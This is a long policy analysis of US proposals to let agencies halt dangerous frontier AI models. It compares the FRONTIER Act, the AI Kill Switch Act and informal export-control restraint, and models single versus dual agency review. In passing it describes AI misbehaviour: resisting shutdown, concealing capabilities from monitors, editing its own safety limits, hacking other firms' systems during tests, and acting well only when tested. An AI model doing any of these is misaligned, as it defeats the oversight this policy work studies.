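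One of Anthropic's suggested restraints would undercut the main argument for a single agency. Under "cabined discretion", the agency could act only on the four listed violations and never on its own assessment of risk, even though it would have the file and the experts to make one. This would make a politically motivated stop harder. But Anthropic did not believe that the Amazon jailbreak made Fable catastrophically dangerous, and under this rule, officials who disagreed would have had to wait for an independent evaluator to agree with them. The framework sets no deadline for evaluators to reassess a system after a new discovery.

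A licence modelled on drug regulation would be much stricter. The company would have to show that its product was safe before selling it, and could not sell it while the review was unfinished. The best argument for this burden of proof is that the developer controls most of the evidence, so officials who have to prove danger depend on the company they are investigating. Amodei uses drugs as a comparison but does not propose rules that strict. A bill in Congress would have the Energy Department study licensing.

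### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Testers, some acting as skilled attackers, would gather data on how likely each model is to escape human control, deceive its operators, threaten critical infrastructure or become a weapon for a foreign adversary. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights.

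Anyone who deployed a model without meeting those duties would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But a developer that had cooperated could lawfully release its model the day after receiving the department's formal report, whatever risks the department had found. The Secretary also could not order a halt if a danger emerged later. A developer that stopped cooperating after release might be in violation, because the bill defines deployment to include providing access, which a hosted service does continuously. The offence would still be withholding information, however dangerous the model was.

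The sponsors deferred the question of stronger powers. The Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommended licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly grow into an active one, but notes that it provides no new funding. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action after the Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

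### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. CAISI would license private organisations to audit developers with more than $500 million in revenue and to judge whether the developers' precautions kept catastrophic risk acceptably low, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Developers that broke the transparency rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction. The summary lists no power for CAISI, or any other agency, to halt a model because it is dangerous.

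The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Safety groups criticized this provision in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and one of them, the Alliance for Secure AI, said the draft fell short of what was needed to keep Americans safe. Many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

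On 23 July, the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill that they had developed from the draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes the missing stop power and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is roughly a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

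A stop would go through several stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

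Every order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once they are met. Perez found this kind of restart rule missing elsewhere. A developer can also apply to have an order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days, compared with the 18 days the June shutdown lasted. But until a final order replaced a provisional one, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a mistaken stop could last for weeks without a court examining the evidence.

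The bill comes close to giving one department both powers. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the evaluators, and the Secretary would issue stop orders after consulting the Under Secretary, whose agreement is not required. But nobody would approve the models themselves. Evaluators would judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas the Secretary could act only if a catastrophe was imminent. A model could therefore fail its evaluation and stay in use. The developer would have to respond to the evaluator's recommendations, but later regulations would determine when corrective action is mandatory.

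These emergency orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export law for that purpose, though they might still be able to issue an export order for another reason, such as suspicions about a particular customer.

In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill beyond its referral to two House committees. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

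### Bottlenecks, capture and weak evaluators

Licensing can delay every new model while officials work through a queue. Amodei similarly warns in his essay that AI-designed medicines could overwhelm drug regulators, whose process typically takes seven or eight years. Even a one-year review of frontier models would amount to a ban on the newest technology. Companies have objected to much lighter requirements, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry resistance to the audits and data-sharing in the June draft.

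The queue would be short, though. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that, at this scale, government assessors could be faster than a private assessment industry built from scratch. An agency could also reserve full reviews for models that are materially more capable, or have weaker safeguards, than those it has already cleared. Under Anthropic's framework, a similar rule determines when a developer has to publish new safety documentation.

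Deadlines would also help, but much depends on what happens when the agency misses one. OpenAI's rival proposal requires CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block them, and developers could release them if it did not finish in time. That avoids the bottleneck by giving up the approval power. Congress could instead let the agency extend a deadline once, provided it publishes its reasons.

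A licensing requirement could benefit large firms if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's ideas would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's framework addresses this concern by exempting most developers. It covers only those that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act requires continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development costs over three years. These thresholds protect start-ups, but they do less for a growing company about to cross one.

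Capture can also mean that the people who check a company become too friendly with it. With only about five developers to oversee, the same officials would deal with the same firms year after year, and might hope to work for them later. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may also seek out lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Random assignment protects better than the FRONTIER Act's licences alone, because a licensed evaluator whom the developer chooses still wants to be hired again.

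Critics are right that today's evaluators are too weak. Congress could quickly give CAISI legal powers, but hiring people who can test frontier models takes longer, especially when developers want to hire them too. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from industry and salaries above the normal civil-service scale. The FRONTIER Act contains no comparable sum. Commenting on OpenAI's plan, the Institute for Security and Technology observes that a mandatory evaluation is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. But a shortage of experts favours keeping both powers in one agency, because a second agency would need its own experts or would have to borrow the first agency's.

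### Acting against an earlier decision

The case for a single agency depends on the agency promptly suspending a system it had approved. If officials hesitate because a halt would expose their mistake, they may use their knowledge of the model to argue that no halt is necessary, and nobody else would have the authority to overrule them.

An agency can suspend a model without admitting that it was wrong to approve it. Users discover new abilities after release and attackers invent new techniques, so officials can often say truthfully that the facts have changed. Permit conditions also help, because an agency that enforces a condition is carrying out its original decision.

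The FRONTIER Act is meant to solve the same problem for private evaluators. An evaluator must report within seven days if it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, and must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. It is also immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it assessed, so it can admit an error with little risk of being sued for damages. But it may lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it flagged the problem and the developer was at fault. An evaluator that missed a problem therefore has a reason to keep quiet, although it could also lose its licence for concealing the problem.

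Public agencies have reputations to protect, even though they do not risk losing a licence. The FAA, for example, grounded the 737 MAX only after foreign regulators had. The history of US drug withdrawals includes many more cases where an agency had to decide whether to reverse its own approval.

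## The case for letting a second agency order a stop

Congress could instead leave one agency to evaluate frontier models and give another the power to halt them. The officials who order a stop would then have no earlier judgement of their own to defend.

### Why an outside agency might act sooner

An agency that evaluates an AI system can become attached to its conclusions even if it never formally approved the system. Anthropic says CAISI endorsed the new Fable 5 safeguards. If someone broke them, CAISI's staff would have to consider whether their own tests had missed something, and they would already have heard the developer's reasons for thinking the weakness minor. Officials at another agency would start from the new evidence. They might still be wrong, but they would be less likely to make the same mistakes as CAISI.

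The two agencies would also see different evidence. Evaluators mostly learn what a model can do under test, whereas an agency that deals with cyberattacks or accidents learns what happens once people use it. A string of break-ins at water utilities could point to a dangerous AI agent before any evaluator reproduced the behaviour. In June the warning about Fable came from Amazon, not from the government bodies that had tested the model before launch.

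A second agency with the power to order a stop can also still act if the evaluating agency fails for reasons unrelated to the model, such as unfilled posts or a director who hopes to work for a developer. Regulators in China and Europe, for instance, grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did.

Two departments in Washington are less independent of each other than two countries are, because both answer to the President. A second department therefore protects against mistakes made by the first, but much less against mistakes made by the administration as a whole. If the White House wants a model to keep running, the Secretary of Homeland Security is unlikely to stop it over the Commerce Department's objection.

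Splitting the work also has a drawback. After the 2010 Gulf oil spill, policymakers reorganised the agencies involved so that each could focus on one mission. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to examine that reasoning. It finds that competing missions harm an agency's performance, but that one agency can still do better than two when the tasks need coordination. Halting an AI model may well need such coordination. To choose a narrow remedy over a full shutdown, officials need to know which safeguard failed and what the remaining ones can still block, and that information is in the evaluator's files.

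### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want the Department of Homeland Security to have the power to order a stop. When they introduced their bill in July, Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Homeland Security act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA would also write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

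The bill applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It covers a company that offers such a system to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. An established developer would meet the revenue test through its older models, but a start-up's first model could be in use for months before the company met it. CISA could fix this when it revises both definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

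Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
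- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

Only one of these requires anyone to have been harmed, so officials would not have to wait for a disaster. But something on the list must already have happened before they could issue an order, and a credible risk would not be enough. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes it as empowering the government to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". That phrase fits a different part of the bill, which covers the technical abilities that CISA might require companies to maintain.

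The loss-of-control definition is broad enough that a minor incident could lead to a shutdown. For example, an AI agent that deletes a file nobody asked it to delete has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The main protection against such a shutdown is the requirement that the ordered action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

The list also deals mainly with systems that misbehave, and it is unclear how far it covers people who misuse them. A hacker who talks a model into writing an attack might count, because he has given it a goal that the developer did not intend. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which may rule out the Fable jailbreak, since researchers discovered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a similar difficulty with the July incident that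 prompted the bill, in which an agent built on OpenAI's models hacked another company during an internal test. Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to both episodes, yet Homeland Security might have lacked the power to issue an order in either.

Once an incident had occurred, the department could make a company cut off one account or one pattern of use, cut off every user, stop the model from running, or shut it down altogether. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder options:

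- slowing the model down or reducing its computing power;
- disabling a single capability;
- moving services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

It would have to take into account the risk that any of these measures would disrupt critical infrastructure. With options like these, officials in June could have ordered a block on Fable's cybersecurity work alone. But CISA would be required only to consider the milder options, so its final rules could leave them out.

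A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn its users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and report to Congress on what it had ordered and why. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, about fifteen times what the smallest covered company earns daily from its technology. But the department could impose the fine only after notice and a chance for a hearing. To stop a defiant company quickly, the department would have to ask the Attorney General to go to court.

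The bill is weakest on what happens after a stop. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The order would have no expiry date, and the bill sets no test for lifting it. A developer that repaired its model in the third week would have no formal way to ask Homeland Security for a restart, because the 48 hours would have passed. The FRONTIER Act handles this much better because its orders expire and it sets criteria for ending them.

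Broadband Breakfast reported that the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Representative Ted Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January. If it lapses, he will be better placed to try again, because House Democrats won the majority in November and have elected him chair of their caucus. On 1 December he announced plans for a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. Lieu wants Congress to set broad standards and let agencies carry them out, according to *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026).

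Bipartisan interest has not yet produced a law. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that in September the Senate blocked a bill by John Kennedy, a Republican, that would have required developers to include a way for humans to shut down their systems. President Trump had threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority.

The FRONTIER Act is another obstacle because it would let only the Commerce Department issue such emergency orders. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, the two departments would probably argue over which could act.

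### Either agency or both

Congress can let either of two agencies order a stop alone, or it can require both to agree. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) worked out how such choices change the mistakes an organisation makes. In their model, fallible people decide which projects to accept. A project goes ahead in a "polyarchy" if any one person accepts it, and in a "hierarchy" only if everyone in the chain does.

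Suppose each person accepts a project with probability *p*, independently of the other. Two people in parallel, where either can accept the project, accept it with probability *p*(2 − *p*). Two in series, where both must accept it, do so with probability *p*². The difference, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is never negative, so the parallel arrangement accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

If either agency can order a model halted (parallel powers), there will be fewer missed stops but more mistaken ones than if both must agree (serial powers). Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, applied similar reasoning to NASA before and after it lost the space shuttle *Challenger*. The political scientist Martin Landau had earlier treated duplication in government as a source of reliability. Heimann extended that work to cover both types of error, since a space agency can launch an unsafe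 shuttle or keep a safe one on the ground.

Suppose each agency, working alone, would stop 70% of dangerous models and wrongly stop 10% of safe ones. The last column of the table applies these invented rates to 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous.

| Who can order a stop | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Out of 10 dangerous and 990 safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency alone | 70% | 10% | 7 dangerous, 99 safe |
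| Either of two agencies | 91% | 19% | about 9 dangerous, 188 safe |
| Only both together | 49% | 1% | about 5 dangerous, 10 safe |

Suppose each agency misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and wrongly stops a safe one 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. If either agency can order a stop, 91% of dangerous models are stopped (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), along with 19% of safe ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If both have to agree, those figures fall to 49% (0.7 × 0.7) and 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

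The two rules differ only when the agencies disagree. Sah and Stiglitz therefore suggest asking whether projects with mixed reviews are worth accepting. With these rates, the agencies would disagree about 42% of dangerous models and 18% of safe ones. Disagreement is therefore a sign of danger, but most of the models they disagree about would still be safe, because safe models are far more common.

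Whether a second agency is worthwhile therefore depends on how many models are dangerous and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, letting another agency order stops catches about two more dangerous models and halts 89 more safe ones. This is worthwhile only if a missed stop does at least 42 times as much harm as a mistaken one. That could easily be true of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it would not be true of one that occasionally gives bad tax advice.

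The case for a second agency is much stronger if the agencies act only on models that have already given cause for concern. If a quarter of those models were dangerous, a missed stop would need to be only about 1.3 times as harmful as a mistaken one to justify giving a second agency the power to order stops. This is a good reason to require an incident or a credible warning before the second agency can act, although the AI Kill Switch Act makes that requirement too narrow.

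A second agency can help even if it is less accurate than the first. Suppose the first agency catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones, while the second, which knows less about AI, catches 40% and wrongly stops 15%. If either agency can order a stop, together they catch 82% of dangerous models but wrongly stop 23.5% of safe ones. The less expert agency should therefore have milder measures available, so that its mistakes do less damage.

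### Whether required consultation becomes a veto

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before determining that an incident had occurred, but it would not need their agreement. The bill would also leave the Commerce Department's export powers in place. Legally, this is close to letting either department stop a model, although each would need different grounds.

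The consultation could cause delay, because the bill sets no deadline for it and makes no exception for emergencies. An official who wanted more time could ask for another round of tests. If the Secretary of Homeland Security went ahead without waiting, the developer could argue in court that no proper consultation had taken place. The delay could also turn into a veto. If the Secretary of Commerce took an objection to the White House, Homeland Security would probably wait for the President to decide.

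An informal veto would cause as many missed stops as a formal one. In the worked example, Homeland Security acting alone would stop 70% of dangerous models, and a veto would lower that share to 49%. If the intelligence director also had to agree, and was equally good at spotting danger, it would fall to 34%.

Consultation is still worthwhile because it would give Homeland Security CAISI's test results, through the Commerce Department. The intelligence agencies may also know that a foreign government is already exploiting a model. A short deadline would keep most of that benefit. Congress could let Homeland Security proceed if it heard nothing within, say, twelve hours. It could also require written objections, so that officials who blocked or slowed a stop would leave a record of their reasons.

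### Shared blind spots

The 91% figure holds only if the two agencies miss dangers independently of each other, which is unlikely in practice. They may rely on the same outside evaluators, hire people with the same training, or get most of their information from the same developer. A dangerous model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass both agencies' tests.

Suppose that neither agency can detect a particular 20% of dangers, and that each still catches 70% of dangers overall. Each must then catch 87.5% of the dangers it can detect. If their misses among those dangers are independent, both agencies miss only about 1.6% of them, so together they catch about 79% of all dangers. The second agency then adds about nine percentage points, instead of the 21 it would add if all their misses were independent.

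If both had to agree, on the other hand, the shared blind spot would raise the share of dangers stopped from 49% to about 61%. The agencies would disagree less often, so requiring agreement would block fewer warranted stops. Frequent agreement between two agencies is therefore not necessarily reassuring, because they may be missing the same dangers.

When CAISI explains its findings to Homeland Security, officials there become better informed, but they may also overlook whatever CAISI overlooked. It would help if they wrote down their own assessment before reading CAISI's.

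Homeland Security would also need its own sources of information. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a developer 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is slow for an emergency and relies on the company's own account. The department would learn more that CAISI did not already know from hospitals, banks and network operators reporting that an AI system had attacked or failed.

### When each agency relies on the other

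Two agencies may also put in less effort than one would, because each expects the other to catch what it misses. The Somerville escalator case, in which the stop button went unpressed, is similar. Suppose a single agency would catch 70% of dangerous models. If two agencies became less vigilant and each caught only 50%, they would still catch 75% between them. At 40% each, they would catch 64%, which is worse than the single agency. The break-even point is about 45% each.

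Shared blind spots make this worse. If both agencies also miss the same 20% of dangers, together they catch fewer than a single agency would once each catches less than about 52% overall. But if only one slackens and the other still catches 70%, the pair catches at least 70%.

Several theorists have found that this could happen to rational officials. Cheng's *Redundancy and Reliability* (2005) shows that adding backup staff can make a system less reliable because people free-ride on one another. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models several legislative overseers watching the same agency. Audits are costly and the others learn whatever one overseer finds, so each has a reason to leave the auditing to someone else. Together they may audit less than would serve their joint interests. CAISI and Homeland Security could have the same incentive if each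 had to share the results of its expensive tests.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) examines when a political leader should give the same task to several agencies that have their own preferences and choose how hard to work. Duplication can help when the agencies' aims differ from the leader's. It helps less if even one agency has similar aims, and several agencies may then achieve less than one. Congress therefore has a good reason to add a second stop power if evaluators are reluctant to reverse themselves, but doing so could make them less diligent if they are already willing to act. Ting also finds that duplication can be unnecessary if the leader can take the task away from an agency that performs badly.

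Rational officials might also respond by becoming stricter about evidence. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, people who can accept a project alone set a higher bar than people in a hierarchy, because nobody will recheck their decision. They also know that others have already rejected many of the projects that reach them. Homeland Security could similarly reason that the danger was probably small if CAISI had looked at a warning and not recommended a stop. This is sensible up to a point, but the more Homeland Security defers to CAISI, the less its separate power adds.

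*Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation*, a laboratory study by Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien, found carelessness instead of this kind of adjustment. People judged whether images of a red circle were "good" or "bad" under a hidden rule, which they had to learn from feedback. After 100 practice rounds alone, most of them worked in pairs for 200 paid rounds. As Sah and Stiglitz predicted, pairs accepted more images when one acceptance was enough than when both members had to accept. But people did not change how strict they were to allow for the number of acceptances required. Those who always went first, or always second, became worse at telling good images from bad.

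Christensen and colleagues interpret this as free-riding by people who could see how to take advantage of their partner. When the order changed randomly each round, the decline disappeared in pairs where one acceptance was enough, and was smaller in pairs where both had to accept. Government agencies resemble the people in fixed positions, since the evaluator nearly always looks first. Congress could randomize the order too by having the two agencies draw lots over who examines each serious warning first. The experiment cannot be used to predict how far an agency's performance would fall, because the participants were sorting circles for small payments and did not risk being blamed for a catastrophe.

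Additional layers of review can also discourage people from raising concerns. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Reitzig and Maciejovsky, which found that middle managers passed along fewer ideas in steeper hierarchies. A CISA analyst with an uncertain warning might keep quiet if three departments were going to scrutinize it.

### Who should agree to a restart

The AI Kill Switch Act does not specify who decides on a restart. Presumably Homeland Security would lift its own order without needing another agency's agreement. Many people would find it natural to require both the evaluator and the stopping agency to approve a restart, since each knows something the other does not.

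A joint decision would catch more bad repairs. With the rates from the worked example, a single agency would let a still-dangerous model return 30% of the time, and two independent agencies would both let it return 9% of the time. If they shared the 20% blind spot, the figure would be about 21%. But the chance that a properly repaired model passed its first review would also fall, from 90% to 81%.

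It would also lengthen the halt. Suppose a repaired model has an even chance of satisfying each agency in any week. One agency would take two weeks on average. Two agencies working at the same time would take nearly 19 days, because the model has to wait for the slower one. If the second started only after the first finished, they would take four weeks. These figures assume neither agency asks for a change that makes the other restart its review. A company such as Cruise, which needed permits from two California agencies to carry paying passengers, could face this kind of delay.

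Giving the restart decision to a single agency does not fully solve the problem if another can still order stops. Sah and Stiglitz show that requiring everyone to accept a project is equivalent to letting anyone veto it. If Homeland Security halted a model again as soon as Commerce cleared it, a restart would in effect require both agencies to agree. The AI Kill Switch Act would not clearly prevent this, because an incident that "has occurred" could justify a second order as well as the first.

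A better rule would let either agency order a short stop but have only one decide whether to restart the model, under published criteria and by a set deadline. The other agency could submit objections before that decision, but afterward it could halt the model again only with new evidence.

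## The case against a new standing power to stop models

Congress could also decline to create a stop power for AI. Some officials believe they can already restrain a dangerous model through existing law and negotiation. Other opponents fear that a government could use the power to punish a company it dislikes, or halt a widely used model on a false alarm.

### Restraint by request

At the House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, questioned whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward for a voluntary review. Kessler, the head of BIS, replied, S&P Global reported, that his agency has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer bypasses the voluntary process in the June executive order, and that companies now know this. On this view, BIS will seldom need to send another letter like the one Anthropic received, because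 developers will cooperate to avoid it. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases, but told another member he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Negotiated restrictions have two advantages. Officials can adapt them to each model, whereas a statute has to define dangerous models in advance, by computing power, revenue or expected damage, and the definition may fit badly once the technology changes. Officials who negotiate can also act before release, when nobody depends on the model yet.

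The best example is GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI had been showing it to the government for about a month when the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology office asked for a limited launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to spot threats before criminals and hostile governments got access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes how CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released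 the model to the public on 9 July.

The delay lasted 13 days and took nothing away from existing users, so it was much less disruptive than the Fable shutdown. But it is unclear how much control officials had. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). If officials could turn customers away, they were exercising an approval power that no statute gives them, using criteria that outsiders did not know. OpenAI complied but objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

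The episode also doesn't show that negotiation works by itself. Fable had been offline for nearly two weeks when the request became public, so OpenAI knew what could happen to a company that refused. Its cooperation is better evidence for Kessler's deterrent than for goodwill.

### The framework of August 2026

The administration then tried to make such reviews routine. On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others at the White House to discuss the voluntary framework that the June executive order required. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called it a draft that day and wrote that it was unclear whether the work was complete. Two days later, Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to it. The White House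 did not plan to publish it.

Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from people familiar with the discussions. According to Nolan, the framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national-security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A developer can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before launch. The model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limited access even for the developer's staff. A mix of administration officials, rather than one agency, would run the review.

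None of these reported terms covers a model already in use. If a danger emerged after launch, officials would still need the developer's consent or some other legal power to act. The review may also come too late to prevent accidents during development. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

A more serious gap is that the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. A stop order cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, so a review before release matters most for these models. Nolan found that some smaller developers worry instead that customers may avoid open models because the government has not reviewed them.

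People who otherwise disagree about regulation criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute thought the result would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach.

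There is a reasonable case for keeping part of the framework secret, because publishing a detailed test of hacking abilities could help attackers. The executive order also allows officials to classify the benchmarking process. But neither point explains why the public cannot know who conducts the review, when it has to end, or how a developer can challenge the result.

### If a company says no

By the government's account, Anthropic refused an informal request in June but obeyed the letter that followed. A company with less to lose might refuse both. It could ask a judge to block the letter, arguing that using a model over the internet is not an export, a question no court has settled. If the judge agreed, the model would keep running and other developers would learn that they could ignore similar letters, which would weaken Kessler's deterrent.

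Even a lawful export order might not stop the model. Anthropic shut out Americans in June only because it could not tell them apart from foreign users. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka observes in *The Off Switch* that the order would have affected far fewer people if Anthropic had collected its users' nationalities. Developers now have a good reason to collect them, and one that did could obey a second order while still serving citizens and permanent residents in the United States, including any criminals among them.

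A company that defied a valid order would risk penalties, but its system could keep running. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether officials could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly, and that if companies did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. An export order would also be slow to enforce against a developer determined to fight it.

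Congressman Lieu makes a similar argument for his AI Kill Switch Act. He calls the June order a "blunt trade instrument" and complains that officials had no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He overstates the second point, since Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations before lifting the restrictions entirely, and the White House negotiated a partial launch of GPT-5.6. Officials can impose partial restrictions under existing powers, but they had no rule for when to do so.

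Broad discretion also lets an agency do nothing. S&P Global, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that by July BIS had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, asked why the agency had not acted on a request from four committee chairmen about high-risk sectors such as chipmaking equipment and subsea cables. BIS may have good reasons for this restraint, and none of it concerned AI models. Still, a developer deciding whether to cooperate will consider both what BIS could do and how likely it is to act.

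### Policy by private letter

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained at the same hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy by writing privately to one company at a time instead of setting binding public rules for the whole industry. Representative Jayapal also raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. The public first learned of the June order from Anthropic, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later, as Harvard Law Review notes. In OpenAI's case, the government made a request and gave the public no order to read.

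Kevin Frazier, who writes on AI law for the libertarian Cato Institute, explained what is wrong with this the day after the order. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, judged it by four principles:

- **Publicity** means that people can know the rules that govern them. The administration left it to Anthropic to announce the order.
- **Prospectivity** means that they can adjust their conduct in advance. Anthropic had discussed cyber risks with officials many times, but almost nobody expected export controls.
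- **Legality** means that officials act only where they have clear authority. Frazier doubts that export rules reach AI models.
- **Generality** means that the government treats like cases alike. Other companies also offered models with advanced cyber capabilities, so Frazier argued that they should have been getting letters too.

He accepts that governments often have to withhold information about enforcement, but not when a decision may deny millions of people access to an important technology. The complaint about prospectivity is especially strong because the administration had signalled the opposite policy. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the previous administration's AI export rule, arguing that the rule would have stifled innovation.

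The August framework may give the companies that have seen it advance notice of the rules, but it isn't public, so nobody else can check whether officials apply it evenly. Representative Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI because there it "can be seen and questioned".

### Klaassen and Frazier's three questions

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, by Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (October 2026), examines proposals for new legislation. It begins with the public alarm behind them, citing a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause its development. Klaassen and Frazier warn that the lawmakers who want kill switches have left it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified.

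The two House bills give the decision to different Secretaries, but the President can remove either Secretary, so the White House could influence the decision under both bills.

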